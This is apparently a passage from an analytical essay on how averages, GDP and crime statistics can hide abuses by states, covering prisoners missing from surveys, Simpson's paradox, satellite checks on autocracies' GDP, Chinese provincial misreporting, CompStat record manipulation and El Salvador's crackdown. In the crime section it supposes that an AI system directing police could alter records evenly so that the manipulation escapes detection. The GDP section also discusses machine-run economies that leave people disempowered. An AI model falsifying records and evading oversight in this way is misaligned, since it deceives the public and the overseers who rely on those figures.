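One per cent is a realistic share. The sociologist Becky Pettit, in *How U.S. Social Indicators Are Skewed* (2012), put the number of people in American prisons and jails at more than 2.3 million, about 1% of adults. Those prisons were not secret, and imprisonment does not in itself violate rights, but a state can evidently lock up that many people while daily life goes on for the rest.

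### When the victims leave the survey

In practice, interviewers do not visit secret prisons. Suppose the detainees were unhappy before their arrest and would have rated their lives at 3. Once they drop out of the survey, the published average rises from 6.00 to (6 − 0.01 × 3) ÷ 0.99, or about 6.03, although nobody is happier. If the survey had included the detainees at their new rating of 1, the average would have fallen to 5.98.

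The direction of the error depends on whom the state locks up. Arresting the poor and desperate raises the average, while arresting contented critics lowers it slightly. If a share *p* of a group is missing from the data, the published average is too high by *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times the gap between the whole group's average and that of the missing people. That multiplier is about 0.01 when 1% are missing and 0.59 when 37% are. An error too small to notice in a national figure can therefore be large for the group that the state locks up most.

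In the United States in 2008, 37% of Black men aged 20 to 34 who had not finished high school were in prison or jail. Pettit's *Invisible Men* (2012) examines how leaving inmates out of surveys affected the country's statistics. Ten of the 13 major federal surveys she lists sample only households, including the Current Population Survey, which is used to calculate the monthly unemployment rate. Pettit used separate government surveys of prisoners to add the inmates back.

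| Men aged 20 to 34 in 2008 | Household survey | With prisoners included |
|---|---|---|
| Black men who had not finished high school | 13.5% | 19% |
| Gap between Black and white men on that measure | 6.3 points | about 11 points |
| Black men who voted | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| White men who voted | 53.0% | 52.1% |
| Black men who had not finished high school and voted, as a share of that group | 33.5% | 20.4% |

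In the household figures, Black men appeared to be catching up with white men in education. With prisoners included, the gap had not narrowed since the early 1990s. Turnout among young Black men without a diploma also appeared to rise, from 22.8% in 1980 to 33.5% in 2008, and scholars offered theories to explain the increase. In Pettit's corrected figures, turnout fell slightly over the same period, from 20.7% to 20.4%.

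The turnout correction includes prisoners, whom all but two states barred from voting, so it counts people who were not allowed to vote as nonvoters. That is the right way to count if the question is how many people have a say in their government, though it would be unfair in a study of civic enthusiasm.

The economic figures had the same fault. Only 26% of young Black men without a diploma had jobs in 2008, a smaller share than were incarcerated. Western and Pettit found that about two-thirds of the rise in young Black men's wages relative to white men's between 1985 and 1998 occurred because low earners dropped out of the wage data when they were imprisoned or otherwise out of work. *The Prison Boom & the Lack of Black Progress after Smith & Welch*, which tried several other ways of filling in the missing data, concluded that Black men's labour-market position relative to white men's was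 no better than in 1970 and possibly worse.

The official figures still leave out prisoners, though fewer Black men are missing from them now because Black men's incarceration rate fell by 44% between 1999 and 2019. In April 2023 American unemployment was 3.4%, its lowest in 50 years. Riley, Kang-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Locked Out of the Labor Market*, counted prisoners as unemployed and got 4.7%. Counting prisoners raised the 2023 rate from 5.3% to 10.9% for Black men and from 2.9% to 4.2% for white men. This overstates the effect somewhat, because it assumes that every prisoner of working age would have or want a job if free, which Riley and colleagues concede is unlikely. But the official surveys also miss many people who have just left prison and have no settled address.

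Surveys can also miss people who are not incarcerated. CEPR's *Understanding and Addressing the Extremely Low Employment Rate of Black Men* cites a 2021 finding that 30% of young Black men did not respond to the Current Population Survey, compared with 13% of people overall. Nonrespondents were more likely to be jobless, and correcting for this lowered the estimated employment rate of young Black men by two percentage points.

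Pettit could correct the household surveys because another part of the government counted prisoners and published the results. Pettit also recounts an earlier case, in which researchers compared the 1940 census with military enlistment records and found that the census had missed 2.8% of draft-eligible men overall but 13% of draft-eligible Black men. If a government detained people in secret, researchers would have no published count of them to use for such a correction.

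Surveys of wellbeing have an even larger gap. *Exposure to Family Member Incarceration and Adult Well-being in the United States* reports that, to its authors' knowledge, no nationally representative American data on wellbeing include people in institutions or people who are homeless.

### When the mix of people changes

An average can also improve while every group it covers gets worse off. In this invented country, life satisfaction falls by 0.2 in both the villages and the cities, yet the national average rises by 0.4.

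| | Share of people, year 1 | Satisfaction, year 1 | Share of people, year 2 | Satisfaction, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 50% | 5.0 | 20% | 4.8 |
| Cities | 50% | 7.0 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Whole country | 100% | 6.0 | 100% | 6.4 |

This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The national figure is a weighted average of the two groups, and the weights have shifted towards the happier one.

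The table fits two different histories. In the first, 30% of the population moved from the villages to the cities and now live as well as other city people. Each of them gained 1.8 points, so the higher average reflects an improvement in many lives. In the second, the country began with 500,000 people in the villages and 500,000 in the cities, and then 375,000 villagers died or fled. The average is the same 6.4 as in the first history, even though everyone who remains is worse off than before.

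This happens in real statistics too. Hern (2013), in *The most misleading statistics of all, thanks to Simpson's Paradox*, reports figures that Floyd Norris compiled for the *New York Times*. The median American wage, after inflation, had risen by 0.9% since 2000, but it had fallen at every level of education, by 7.9% for people who left high school early, 4.7% for high-school graduates, 7.6% for people with some college education and 1.2% for people with a degree. The overall median rose because more workers had degrees than before, and people with degrees earn more.

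When Downey extended the comparison to 2019 in *Simpson's paradox and real wages*, he found much the same pattern, except that the least educated were now doing slightly better than in 2000. He suspected that this improvement might be another illusion, because the data cover only full-time workers, and a group's median can rise when its worst-paid members lose their jobs.

Changes in a population's makeup can hide progress as well. Brookings' *When average isn't good enough* reports that the average maths score of American 17-year-olds fell by a point between 1992 and 2012, while the scores of white, Black and Hispanic students each rose slightly.

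The remedy is to hold the groups' shares constant. With half the people in each group in both years, the invented country's average falls from 6.0 to 5.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) sets out the theorem that a reversal cannot occur if the groups have the same shares on both sides of the comparison. It also cites simulations in which full reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. Even without a reversal, a changing mix can mislead people by making a steep decline look shallow.

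### Can gains to some people cancel a wrong to others?

Better data would fix errors caused by leaving people out and by changing groups, but even a perfect average could hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose two countries both have a true average of 6. The first has nobody in secret detention, while the second has 1% of its people there and the rest are slightly happier than people in the first. John Rawls and Robert Nozick explained why the second country's total is not enough to judge it by.

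In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued against utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. A person can sensibly endure an hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Rawls said that utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society and accept one person's loss for the sake of a larger gain to someone else. But unlike the dentist's patient, a person detained for the benefit of others doesn't receive that benefit. Philosophers call this objection the *separateness of persons*.

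Nozick began from the same thought in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and drew a stricter conclusion. He argued that there are "only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives", and no social being that suffers a little now for its own later good. Sacrificing one person therefore uses that person to benefit others. So he treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. According to Pomona College's account of Nozick, rights are not themselves a goal to maximise, so a government may not violate one person's rights even to reduce the total number of violations.

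If Nozick is right that rights are side constraints, no sum can certify that a government respects them. In a sum, gains to some people can offset losses to others, and side constraints forbid that exchange.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* argues that both men dismissed utilitarianism too quickly. A utilitarian can start from the idea that it is rational to reduce suffering whoever bears it, without imagining society as one giant person. The visit to the dentist is then the special case in which only one person is involved. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick on different grounds, for moving from "to some extent" to "entirely". One can accept that people's separateness counts against sacrificing them without accepting that it rules out every sacrifice.

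In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) defend adding up gains and losses across people. They point out that those who would benefit from a sacrifice are separate individuals too. If it were always wrong to make someone bear an uncompensated loss for others, the state could not tax the rich to help the poor. Utilitarians also need not treat people as interchangeable, just as an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others can still mourn the one she lost.

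The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a case that seems to count against adding up benefits across people. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, and rescuing him from an hour of severe pain means interrupting a football match. Most people think the station should rescue him however many viewers are enjoying the match. Derek Parfit proposed that this is because Jones is so much worse off than the viewers, and benefits to the worse-off count for more. On that view, we can still add up benefits if we weight them by how badly off the recipients are.

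Parfit also argued against refusing to add up small benefits. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, we make that choice once for each person, and everyone gains a year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained about two years.

This is a serious case for aggregation, and anyone who accepts it should find the figure of 5.95 less damning. The figure is an accurate measure of how much the detentions lowered average satisfaction, and a real gain of half a point for everyone else would outweigh that loss almost ten times over. But the argument is about whether a wrong can be worth committing, and certifying a society requires knowing whether one is happening. A utilitarian who knows only that the average is 6 cannot tell whether 1% of people are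 in cells. She has good reason to find out, since releasing them might raise the total further.

### What a closer look at the distribution recovers

Statistical offices can recover some of what an average hides by also publishing the lowest scores, the score that a tenth of people fall below (the 10th percentile), or separate figures for each group. From 2018 to 2019, for example, the median American wage rose by 1.0%, but wages at the 10th percentile fell by 0.7%, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *What is the state of U.S. wages?*.

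The next table applies these measures to the secret detentions, assuming that answers followed a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 before the detentions. In the middle column, the detainees had been typical citizens and the survey still reaches them. In the last column, they would have answered about 3 and are missing from the survey.

| Statistic | Before the detentions | Detainees answer 1 | Detainees are missing |
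|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.00 | 5.95 | 6.03 |
| 10th percentile | 3.44 | 3.33 | 3.54 |
| 1st percentile | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Share answering 1 or lower | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

When the survey reaches the detainees, the share of people with very low scores is by far the best signal. In a sample of 1,000, the number of such people would rise from about 6 to about 16, which a careful statistician might notice. The minimum score is less useful, because in a large country somebody always gives the lowest possible answer. An average that gives extra weight to low scores, in the spirit of Parfit's proposal, does a little better than the ordinary one. For example, if everyone starts at 6, the geometric mean falls by 0.11 when the detainees drop to 1.

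When the survey misses the detainees, the share of people with very low scores returns to where it started, and the 10th percentile rises by 0.10, about three times as much as the average. Publishing figures for the worst-off citizens therefore makes it harder for a government to hide people the survey still reaches, but it can make the government look even better if those citizens are missing from the survey.

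Percentiles also don't show who gave which score. If a state detains 1% of its people and cures another 1% of a miserable illness, the distribution of scores may not change. A prisoner and a grieving widower can both answer 1, but Nozick's constraint concerns what somebody did to the prisoner, which the score doesn't record.

Breaking the figures down by group can help more. If all the detainees belong to a minority that makes up 2% of the country, half the minority is detained and its average falls from 6 to 3.5. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 20 members of the minority, which would probably be enough to detect a fall that large if interviewers reached the detainees.

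A breakdown by group can mislead more than the national figure if it leaves out prisoners, because it isolates the groups with the most people missing. In *Incarceration and Invisible Inequality*, Western reports that joblessness among Black men aged 22 to 30 without a college education was 29.9% in the household survey in 2000, and 42.1% with prisoners included. In Michigan in 2023, official figures showed Black men as only 1.1 times as likely as white men to be unemployed. Riley and colleagues put the ratio at 2.3 with prisoners included.

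Breaking an average down by group can also miss a harm if the groups are poorly chosen. Suppose the government detains people who complained about its decisions, and they make up the same share of every region, age group and sex. Even if the survey reaches every detainee, a table broken down by region, age and sex will show satisfaction down by about 0.05 in each group.

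## Can GDP be trusted, and what does it leave out?

GDP figures are often inaccurate, although we assumed accurate records when calculating hidden harm. Economists can use satellite data to estimate the size of the errors. Even accurate figures can mislead, because GDP can double while a country's people consume less than before.

### How a statistical office arrives at GDP

Statisticians can calculate GDP in three ways, which should give the same answer. They can add up what every business and public body produces, minus the inputs it bought from others. They can add up final spending by households and government, investment, and exports minus imports. Or they can add up incomes, mainly wages and profits. Each method requires judgement. Street traders rarely keep books, so statisticians have to guess at their output. Most government services have no market price, so statisticians value them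 at what they cost. If a ministry hires a thousand inspectors, GDP therefore rises by roughly their pay, regardless of what their work achieves.

Inflation leaves the most room for a quiet adjustment. Suppose total spending rises by 8% in a year when prices rise by 6%, so that real growth is about 2%. If the office reports inflation of 4%, growth becomes about 4%, and nobody has had to invent a single factory. Sweden's foreign minister accuses Russia of doing this, Fortune (2026) reports. Russia put inflation in 2024 at 10%, while its central bank raised interest rates to 21%. (That gap is suggestive at most, since a central bank fighting inflation will usually set rates above it.)

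### Checking the accounts from orbit

The best-known outside check on GDP uses satellite measurements of light at night. The United States Air Force built the weather satellites to detect moonlit clouds, but their sensors also picked up the lights of towns. Each satellite passes over every place on Earth once a night, and the archive gives each patch of roughly one square kilometre a yearly brightness score from 0 to 63. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, were the first to use these scores to measure growth. They reasoned that almost everything people consume in the evening requires light, so places get brighter as they get richer. They found that when a country's lights grow by 1%, its measured GDP grows by about 0.3%, a ratio economists call an *elasticity*. For countries with very poor statistics, they got their best estimate of growth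 by giving about equal weight to the official figure and the lights. This estimate differed from the official figure by up to three percentage points a year.

Night lights are an *independent measure*, one whose instruments, data and staff the government does not control. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used them to find out whether authoritarian governments exaggerate. He took 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and an index of political freedom compiled by the organisation Freedom House. In simplified form, his regression is:

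log of reported GDP = country effect + year effect + (*a* + *b* × autocracy) × log of lights + other terms

The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as a habit of lighting motorways, and the year effect absorbs changes that affect all of them at once, such as a new satellite. With both accounted for, the model estimates how much reported GDP rises when a country gets brighter. If *b* is zero, a given increase in brightness goes with the same reported growth under every kind of government.

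Martinez found that *b* is positive. His main estimates imply that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. In the Becker Friedman Institute's example, an autocracy whose economy grew by 2% would report 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that grew by 49% over twenty years would report growth of 70%. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period are democracies according to official figures, compared with ten after his correction.

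A positive *b* could arise without anyone lying, because growth under autocracy might produce less light. Martinez therefore compared countries while allowing for many other differences, including their level of development and the structure of their economies, and the gap remained. He also tested whether the gap is larger when governments have more to gain from exaggerating and when there is less to stop them. It is larger in both situations, which we would mostly not expect if governments were reporting honestly.

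Authoritarian governments exaggerate government consumption and public investment, the components of GDP for which no outside record exists. They do not inflate components that outsiders can verify, such as international trade. Every export is another country's import, so a foreign customs office also records it. Readers of these governments' accounts should therefore trust the verifiable components much more than the rest, and should be most suspicious of growth that consists of the government's own spending.

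This error also affects comparisons between political systems. Alvarez, Geloso and Scheck (2024), in *Revisiting the relationship between economic freedom and development*, argue that studies linking economic freedom to prosperity have, if anything, understated the link, because autocracies report figures that make them look richer than they are.

### What the lights miss

Night lights are a rough measure of economic growth. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) found that the elasticity between lights and GDP varies with the size of the area, the period and the satellite. In the United States, lights have been dimming while GDP grows. Across 3,109 American counties, GDP growth was associated with newly lit land, while changes in the brightness of land already lit predicted almost none of it. The paper gives the example of an Iowa diner that stays open until 9pm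 because grain prices are up. The newer satellites pass over at about 1.30 in the morning, so they would miss the diner's later hours but detect a new suburb in Phoenix, where the street lamps burn all night.

Gibson and colleagues also reran the 2012 analysis by Henderson and colleagues, which appeared to explain 77% of the variation in GDP over time. Most of that came from the year effects, and without them the figure was 21%. Lights are much better at showing which places are rich than which are getting richer, but Martinez needs them to measure growth.

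Noise in the lights data would blur the link between light and GDP growth under every kind of government. Martinez's result would show a false gap only if that link differed between autocracies and democracies for some reason other than dishonest reporting. Gibson and colleagues found one possible reason, though they did not set out to test Martinez's result. In China and Indonesia, the same increase in brightness goes with more GDP growth in metropolitan areas than elsewhere, while in the United States the pattern is reversed. An autocracy that grew mainly through its big cities could therefore appear to exaggerate its GDP growth even if it reported it honestly. Martinez's adjustments for economic structure should account for some of this, but perhaps not all.

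Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, dealt with the problem by giving each country its own elasticity, to reflect its latitude, electrification and habits. Their estimates of manipulation are much smaller than those in an early version of Martinez's paper or in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, where Magee and Doces estimated that dictatorships exaggerate growth by about one percentage point a year. But their method can't detect exaggeration at a constant rate. If a government multiplies its growth by 1.35 every year, the exaggeration becomes part of that country's elasticity. The true amount of manipulation may well lie between their estimates and the higher ones.

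Chan and colleagues also found that in democracies, when official growth ran 1% ahead of growth estimated from the lights, the share of people intending to vote for the government later rose by about 0.5%. They found no such pattern in autocracies. Elections give a government a reason to exaggerate growth as well as a risk of getting caught.

Some of the technical faults in the satellite data can be corrected. The old sensors could not record brightness above 63, they blurred light into neighbouring areas, and their readings did not match those of later satellites. *Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) corrects for all three faults in a series running from 1992 to 2023, which predicts local development in poor countries better than the raw data do. A better sensor would still not show whether growth produces less light under autocracy.

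Official GDP figures and estimates from night lights can differ widely, as they do for Russia. Russia reported growth of about 13% between 2020 and 2024, while Sweden's government says the lights imply that the economy shrank by 8%. An exaggeration of the size Martinez found would reduce 13% to about 10%, so Sweden, which is hardly neutral, is alleging much more than the average autocrat's exaggeration. Executive Digest's *A economia russa parece resistir nos números* (2026) describes a separate night-lights study of more than a thousand Russian cities, which found a significant slowdown since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a much milder result than the contraction Sweden alleges.

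### How China's provinces report their growth

Research on China can show who changes the numbers and why, which studies of many countries cannot. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes local statistical bureaus that formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics but in practice answer to local governments, which fund them and promote their staff. Local officials are rewarded for meeting growth and investment targets, so the bureaus are measuring the performance of their own employers.

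Several signs suggest that this matters. In data that the political-science site Good Authority discusses, very few provinces report growth below their target, and many report growth just above it. A burst of real effort at the end of the year could produce that pattern, but it would less easily explain the electricity data. In the 2000s, provinces' reported growth exceeded the growth in their electricity use by about one percentage point more in years when they changed their governor or party secretary. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told American diplomats in 2007, when he ran Liaoning province, that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he watched electricity, rail freight and bank loans instead.

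The national bureau corrects for this problem. Since the mid-2000s, the provinces' GDP figures have added up to about 5% more than the national total, because the bureau marks down what they report. On the production side, the whole gap is in industry. On the spending side, it is in investment, where the provinces' total exceeded the national one by 13% of GDP in 2016, partly offset by an opposite gap in net exports. Officials earn promotions for the figures that are falsified. They have no target for consumption, where there is almost no gap, though the absence of corrections doesn't prove that the consumption figures are right.

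Chen and colleagues then used value-added tax revenue to test whether the corrections were large enough. Firms pay this tax on their output, and a separate agency collects it, so the revenue gives a second record of production. By this test, the national figures were roughly accurate until 2007 or 2008. After that, the provinces exaggerated more, and the bureau did not increase its corrections to match. Chen and colleagues estimate that growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official rate. They repeated the exercise with satellite lights, electricity, rail cargo, national tax revenue and trade, and the resulting adjustments for each province closely matched the first set.

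The central authority knew its agents were exaggerating and held the firm-level data, but after keeping up with them for some years it fell behind. A reform in 2012 had firms enter their figures directly into a central database, but local governments still found ways to skew them. Outsiders also lost a way to check the figures when the bureau restricted access to its firm-level records after 2007.

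### When the figure is true

Even an exactly correct GDP figure is a poor guide to how people live. GDP counts spending whether or not it serves them, so it includes tanks as well as school meals. Bank of Finland analysts calculated that almost all of Russia's growth since the invasion of Ukraine has come from industries linked to the war, according to The Moscow Times' *Гражданская экономика России встала* (2026). The industries that include arms production, together with public administration and military security, have grown by more than 40% since the start of 2022.

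An economy run by AI could take this much further. GDP counts final purchases and leaves out inputs that a business uses up to make something else. If one automated company rents computing time from another to design a turbine, GDP does not count the rent separately, because it is already in the price of the turbine. But the turbine will last for years, so it counts as investment, which is a final purchase. Machines that trade with one another can therefore raise GDP without limit, as long as they keep turning their inputs into more machines.

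Here is an invented country with a constant population and no inflation.

| Spending | At the start | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 60 | 50 |
| Investment in machines, data centres and power stations | 20 | 110 |
| Government | 20 | 40 |
| GDP | 100 | 200 |

According to accurate figures, GDP has grown by a strong 3.5% a year, while households consume a sixth less than they did.

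People invest in order to consume later, so if the machines' owners are people who want to consume, there is good reason to expect the pattern to reverse and consumption to boom eventually. There is less reason to expect this if governments are building up their strength against rivals, or if AI systems run companies that reinvest everything because their competitors do. For the first several years, a healthy investment boom and a permanent diversion of resources from people would look the same in the accounts.

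### What other series would show

Three other statistics could reveal the problem. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers. The *household consumption share* is household spending as a fraction of GDP. *Median real income* is the income of the person in the middle of the distribution, adjusted for inflation. The next table compares three futures for the invented country, all with a GDP of 200. It assumes that households spend everything they receive and that all ordinary households earn the same.

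| Outcome | Labour share | Household consumption share | Median real income (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 100 |
| Machines build more machines | 25% | 25% | 83 |
| A few owners consume the gains | 25% | 60% | 83 |
| The state pays everyone a stipend | 25% | 60% | 200 |

The labour share falls in all three futures, including the one where everybody's income doubles, so a fall does not always mean that living standards have dropped. It may still correctly indicate a loss of bargaining power, since people who live on a stipend cannot threaten to strike. The labour share can also stay high when it should fall, because it includes the enormous salaries of a few engineers and the wages of people whom the state keeps in pointless or compulsory jobs.

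Household consumption reveals the first future but not the second, because it includes spending on yachts as well as rice. The level of consumption matters as well as its share of GDP. If GDP doubles from 100 to 200 and consumption rises from 60 to 80, the share falls to 40% even though households consume a third more. Invented investment also makes the households' share look smaller than it is. Chen and colleagues estimated that China's true investment rate in 2016 was about seven percentage points below the official one.

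Median income does best in the table: it flags both bad futures and does not flag the stipend. But it describes only one point in the distribution, so everyone in the poorest third could lose half their income without changing the median. Like the unemployment rate that Pettit corrected, it usually comes from surveys that leave out prisoners. It also depends on the price index. If statisticians decide that this year's AI assistant is worth ten of last year's, measured real income can rise for people who can no longer afford their rent.

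The stipend economy passes two of the three tests. If the recipients have no power to keep the stipend coming, it is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. The national accounts don't record whether recipients have that power.

Night lights would be harder to interpret in such a country. They track growth because people switch on lamps when they work, shop and build houses, but machines can work in the dark. GDP could double without the lights changing, and an analyst using Martinez's method would wrongly suspect fraud. The lights might then be a better guide to how people were living than to GDP, though nobody has tested this.

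### What GDP registers when a state wrongs its people

Some abuses do reduce GDP. A government that kills or drives out much of its workforce loses what those people produced, and one that seizes businesses at will frightens investors. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview, Martinez said that "a catastrophe is hard to hide" and pointed to Venezuela, where people could see that things were going badly whatever the government published. He was talking about an economic collapse, which almost everybody experiences directly, unlike a secret prison in another province.

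Many other abuses leave GDP unchanged or raise it. GDP counts building a prison as investment and the guards' pay as government output. It also includes whatever forced labourers make. If officials take a family's house and give it to a loyal supporter, GDP does not change, because no one has produced anything. Benefit payments are transfers, which are not counted directly in GDP, so a state that wrongly cuts off disabled people and spends the money on software may show no loss in GDP.

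The most obvious way that locking people up lowers GDP is through their lost work, and this loss shrinks in an AI-run economy. If workers are paid roughly what they add to output, detaining a typical 1% of the workforce lowers GDP by about 1% of labour's share of GDP. In the invented country, labour's share falls from 60% to 25% over twenty years, so the loss falls from 0.6% of GDP to 0.25%, which is less than a month of the country's growth.

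## What does a falling crime rate prove?

The crime rate is usually the number of offences the police record in a year per 100,000 people. It falls when people commit fewer crimes, but also when the police record fewer of them. Because the law seldom treats the state's own acts as crimes, a government can lower the rate without falsifying records while harming people itself. Detentions that would reduce an automated economy's output by less than a month's growth might improve its crime rate.

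### From an event to a statistic

Before a crime can appear in the right column of the statistics, somebody has to notice it, somebody has to report it, and the police have to record it and classify it correctly. Each step loses some crimes:

recorded crimes = crimes committed × share noticed × share reported × share recorded × share classified correctly

Suppose people in a city commit 1,000 serious crimes a year. Somebody notices 90% of them, victims or witnesses report half of those, and the police record 80% of the reports and classify 90% of the records as serious. The official total is 324. If each of the four shares drops by five percentage points, the official total falls by about a quarter, to 244, even though people commit as many serious crimes as before.

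A murder goes unnoticed if the killer hides the body well. Victims stop reporting crimes if they fear the police or think reporting is pointless. The police may also listen to a victim and write nothing down. In England and Wales, inspectors estimated in 2014 that forces recorded only 80.5% of the crimes they should have, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024).

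Misclassification can be the most dangerous failure. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) recounts several cases that journalists uncovered. In 2002, New York police under pressure to show weekly falls in crime recorded a string of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing and other minor offences. Nobody spotted the pattern for two months, while the attacker grew bolder, until he confessed and a detective searched the files for the incidents. In Chicago, police kept the murder count down by opening "noncriminal death investigations". One concerned a woman whose naked body lay in an abandoned warehouse, with evidence that somebody had tied her to a chair and gagged her.

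### What happens when police answer for the numbers

The New York cases date from the era of CompStat, a management system the city's police introduced in 1994. Under CompStat, commanders have to answer for the crime figures in their areas at regular and often combative meetings. Most American forces now use something similar. CompStat's defenders think it transformed policing, and City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies* credits it with cutting crime in New York by 77%.

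Eckhouse uses a model to explain why such a system might go wrong even with well-meaning officers. An officer can take a nap, do quick work with a sure result (such as arresting people for carrying drugs), or start a long investigation that may fail. A supervisor who checks cannot tell a stalled investigation from a nap, and punishes both. If *m* is the chance of a check, *z* the penalty and *p* the chance that the investigation succeeds, the expected penalty is *mz* for napping, (1 − *p*)*mz* for investigating and zero for making quick arrests.

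Here is the model with invented payoffs and a 40% chance that the investigation succeeds.

| Officer's choice | Payoff without checks | Payoff when *mz* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nap | 6 | 3.0 |
| Long investigation | 5 | 3.2 |
| Quick arrests | 4 | 4.0 |

No amount of checking will make this officer investigate, even though the officer prefers investigating to petty arrests. Investigating beats napping only once *mz* is above 2.5, and by then quick arrests beat both. Altering a record is also quick and sure to produce a result, so the model predicts more petty arrests and more manipulation of records.

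Manipulation is hard to measure because researchers see only the altered data. Eckhouse found some evidence of it in the category "unfounded", which American police use for reports of crimes that they decide never happened. Many people wrongly believe that false rape allegations are common, which gives officers an excuse to dismiss rape reports. They have no such excuse for car thefts or murders. If CompStat had only improved record-keeping, the unfounded share should have changed for all three crimes.

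She compared 47 large city forces before and after they adopted the system, using data from 1990 to 2013, and removed changes that affected all the cities at once. After adoption, the share of rapes that police declared unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points, a 28% increase relative to the average of 6.8%. The shares for car theft and murder did not change meaningfully. Forces also made at least 3,500 more minor arrests per city each year, or over 20,000 if the average includes New York. Recorded serious crime did not fall. Police did clear more rape cases, but the extra unfounded reports explain more than half of that improvement.

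Cities chose when to adopt CompStat, so another change, such as the election of a tougher mayor, might explain part of this. An average across 47 cities also can't rule out that the system helped in New York. But the estimate of manipulation is probably too low, because a felony that an officer downgrades to a misdemeanour doesn't show up in the national data.

Eckhouse could detect the manipulation because officers concentrated it in the types of offence where they had an excuse. An AI system that directed the police and kept their records could spread small changes to those records evenly across every type of offence. In her comparison with car theft and murder, the manipulation would then look like better record-keeping.

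### The police figures that lost their quality mark

In January 2014, the statistics regulator for England and Wales publicly withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from police-recorded crime figures. Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014) reported that these figures had been diverging from a large household survey for a decade, and that serving and former officers had told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated them. According to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Police crime figures can't be trusted*, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had warned that police records overstated how fast crime was falling.

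The regulator set 16 requirements for restoring the mark (Pullinger (2015), in *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*). Regular inspections followed, and recording accuracy rose from 80.5% to 92.4% by 2022. That improvement would by itself raise recorded crime by about 15%, so a government that judged its police by the crime rate would have punished them for recording crime more accurately.

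Passing inspections then became a target as well. Some forces told the Office for Statistics Regulation that they record doubtful crimes for fear of failing an inspection, and the inspectorate estimates that several forces now record too many. Some forces also use automated tools to check their records. The regulator welcomed these tools but warned that forces might come to rely on them and stop looking for the causes of errors.

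More than twelve years later, the police figures have not regained their accreditation. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), published in July, classes the survey estimates as "accredited official statistics", the new name for the same standard, but police-recorded crime still only as "official statistics".

### When the state does the harm

Police should record a kidnapping if a gang locks a man in a cellar, but there is usually no crime to record if officers lock an innocent man in a cell under an emergency law. If the officers beat him there, the assault enters the crime figures only if their colleagues record it.

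Repression can also reduce ordinary crime. Mass arrests take some real offenders off the streets along with innocent people, and frightened people stay at home. China's algorithmic policing of Xinjiang, which a later section covers, was officially a campaign for public safety. A very low crime rate is therefore good evidence that public order has not collapsed, but little evidence of how the state keeps order.

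### How far murder fell in El Salvador

El Salvador shows how large both effects can be. Ten years ago it was one of the most violent countries in the world, largely because of two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18. In this table, the figures up to 2024 come from El Salvador Info's *El Salvador Homicide Rate in 2025*, and the 2025 figures come from The Tico Times' *El Salvador Reports Record Low Homicide Rate Due To Gang Crackdown* (2026).

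| Year | Official homicides | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6,656 | 103.0 |
| 2019 | 2,398 | 35.8 |
| 2021 | 1,147 | 18.1 |
| 2022 | 496 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 154 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | 114 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 82 | 1.3 |

El Salvador's security minister, Gustavo Villatoro, counted 61 homicides in 2026 up to 17 November (Parada, 2026, *Gobierno salvadoreño contabiliza 61 homicidios en 2026*). At that pace, the rate for the year would be about 1.1 per 100,000 people, a record low. President Nayib Bukele had shared an even lower figure of 0.90 in July (El Salvador in English, 2026, *El Salvador Records Lowest Homicide Rate in Its Modern History*).

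More than four-fifths of the fall in El Salvador's homicide rate since 2015 happened before President Nayib Bukele's crackdown began in March 2022. That month, 87 people were murdered in three days, and the legislature responded with a state of exception, which suspended constitutional rights and let the security forces arrest people without a warrant. By December the prison population had grown from 40,000 to 100,000.

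*Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy* (Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the crackdown reduced homicides. It compares the country with a "synthetic" El Salvador, a weighted average of six nearby countries whose murder rate had closely followed the real one until March 2022. By this comparison, the crackdown had reduced homicides by about 80% by the end of 2023, saving roughly 1,000 lives a year in a country of some 6.3 million people. A second method, which compared Salvadoran departments with Honduran ones up to the end of 2022, gave a reduction of 48%. Mass detention explained about half of the decline.

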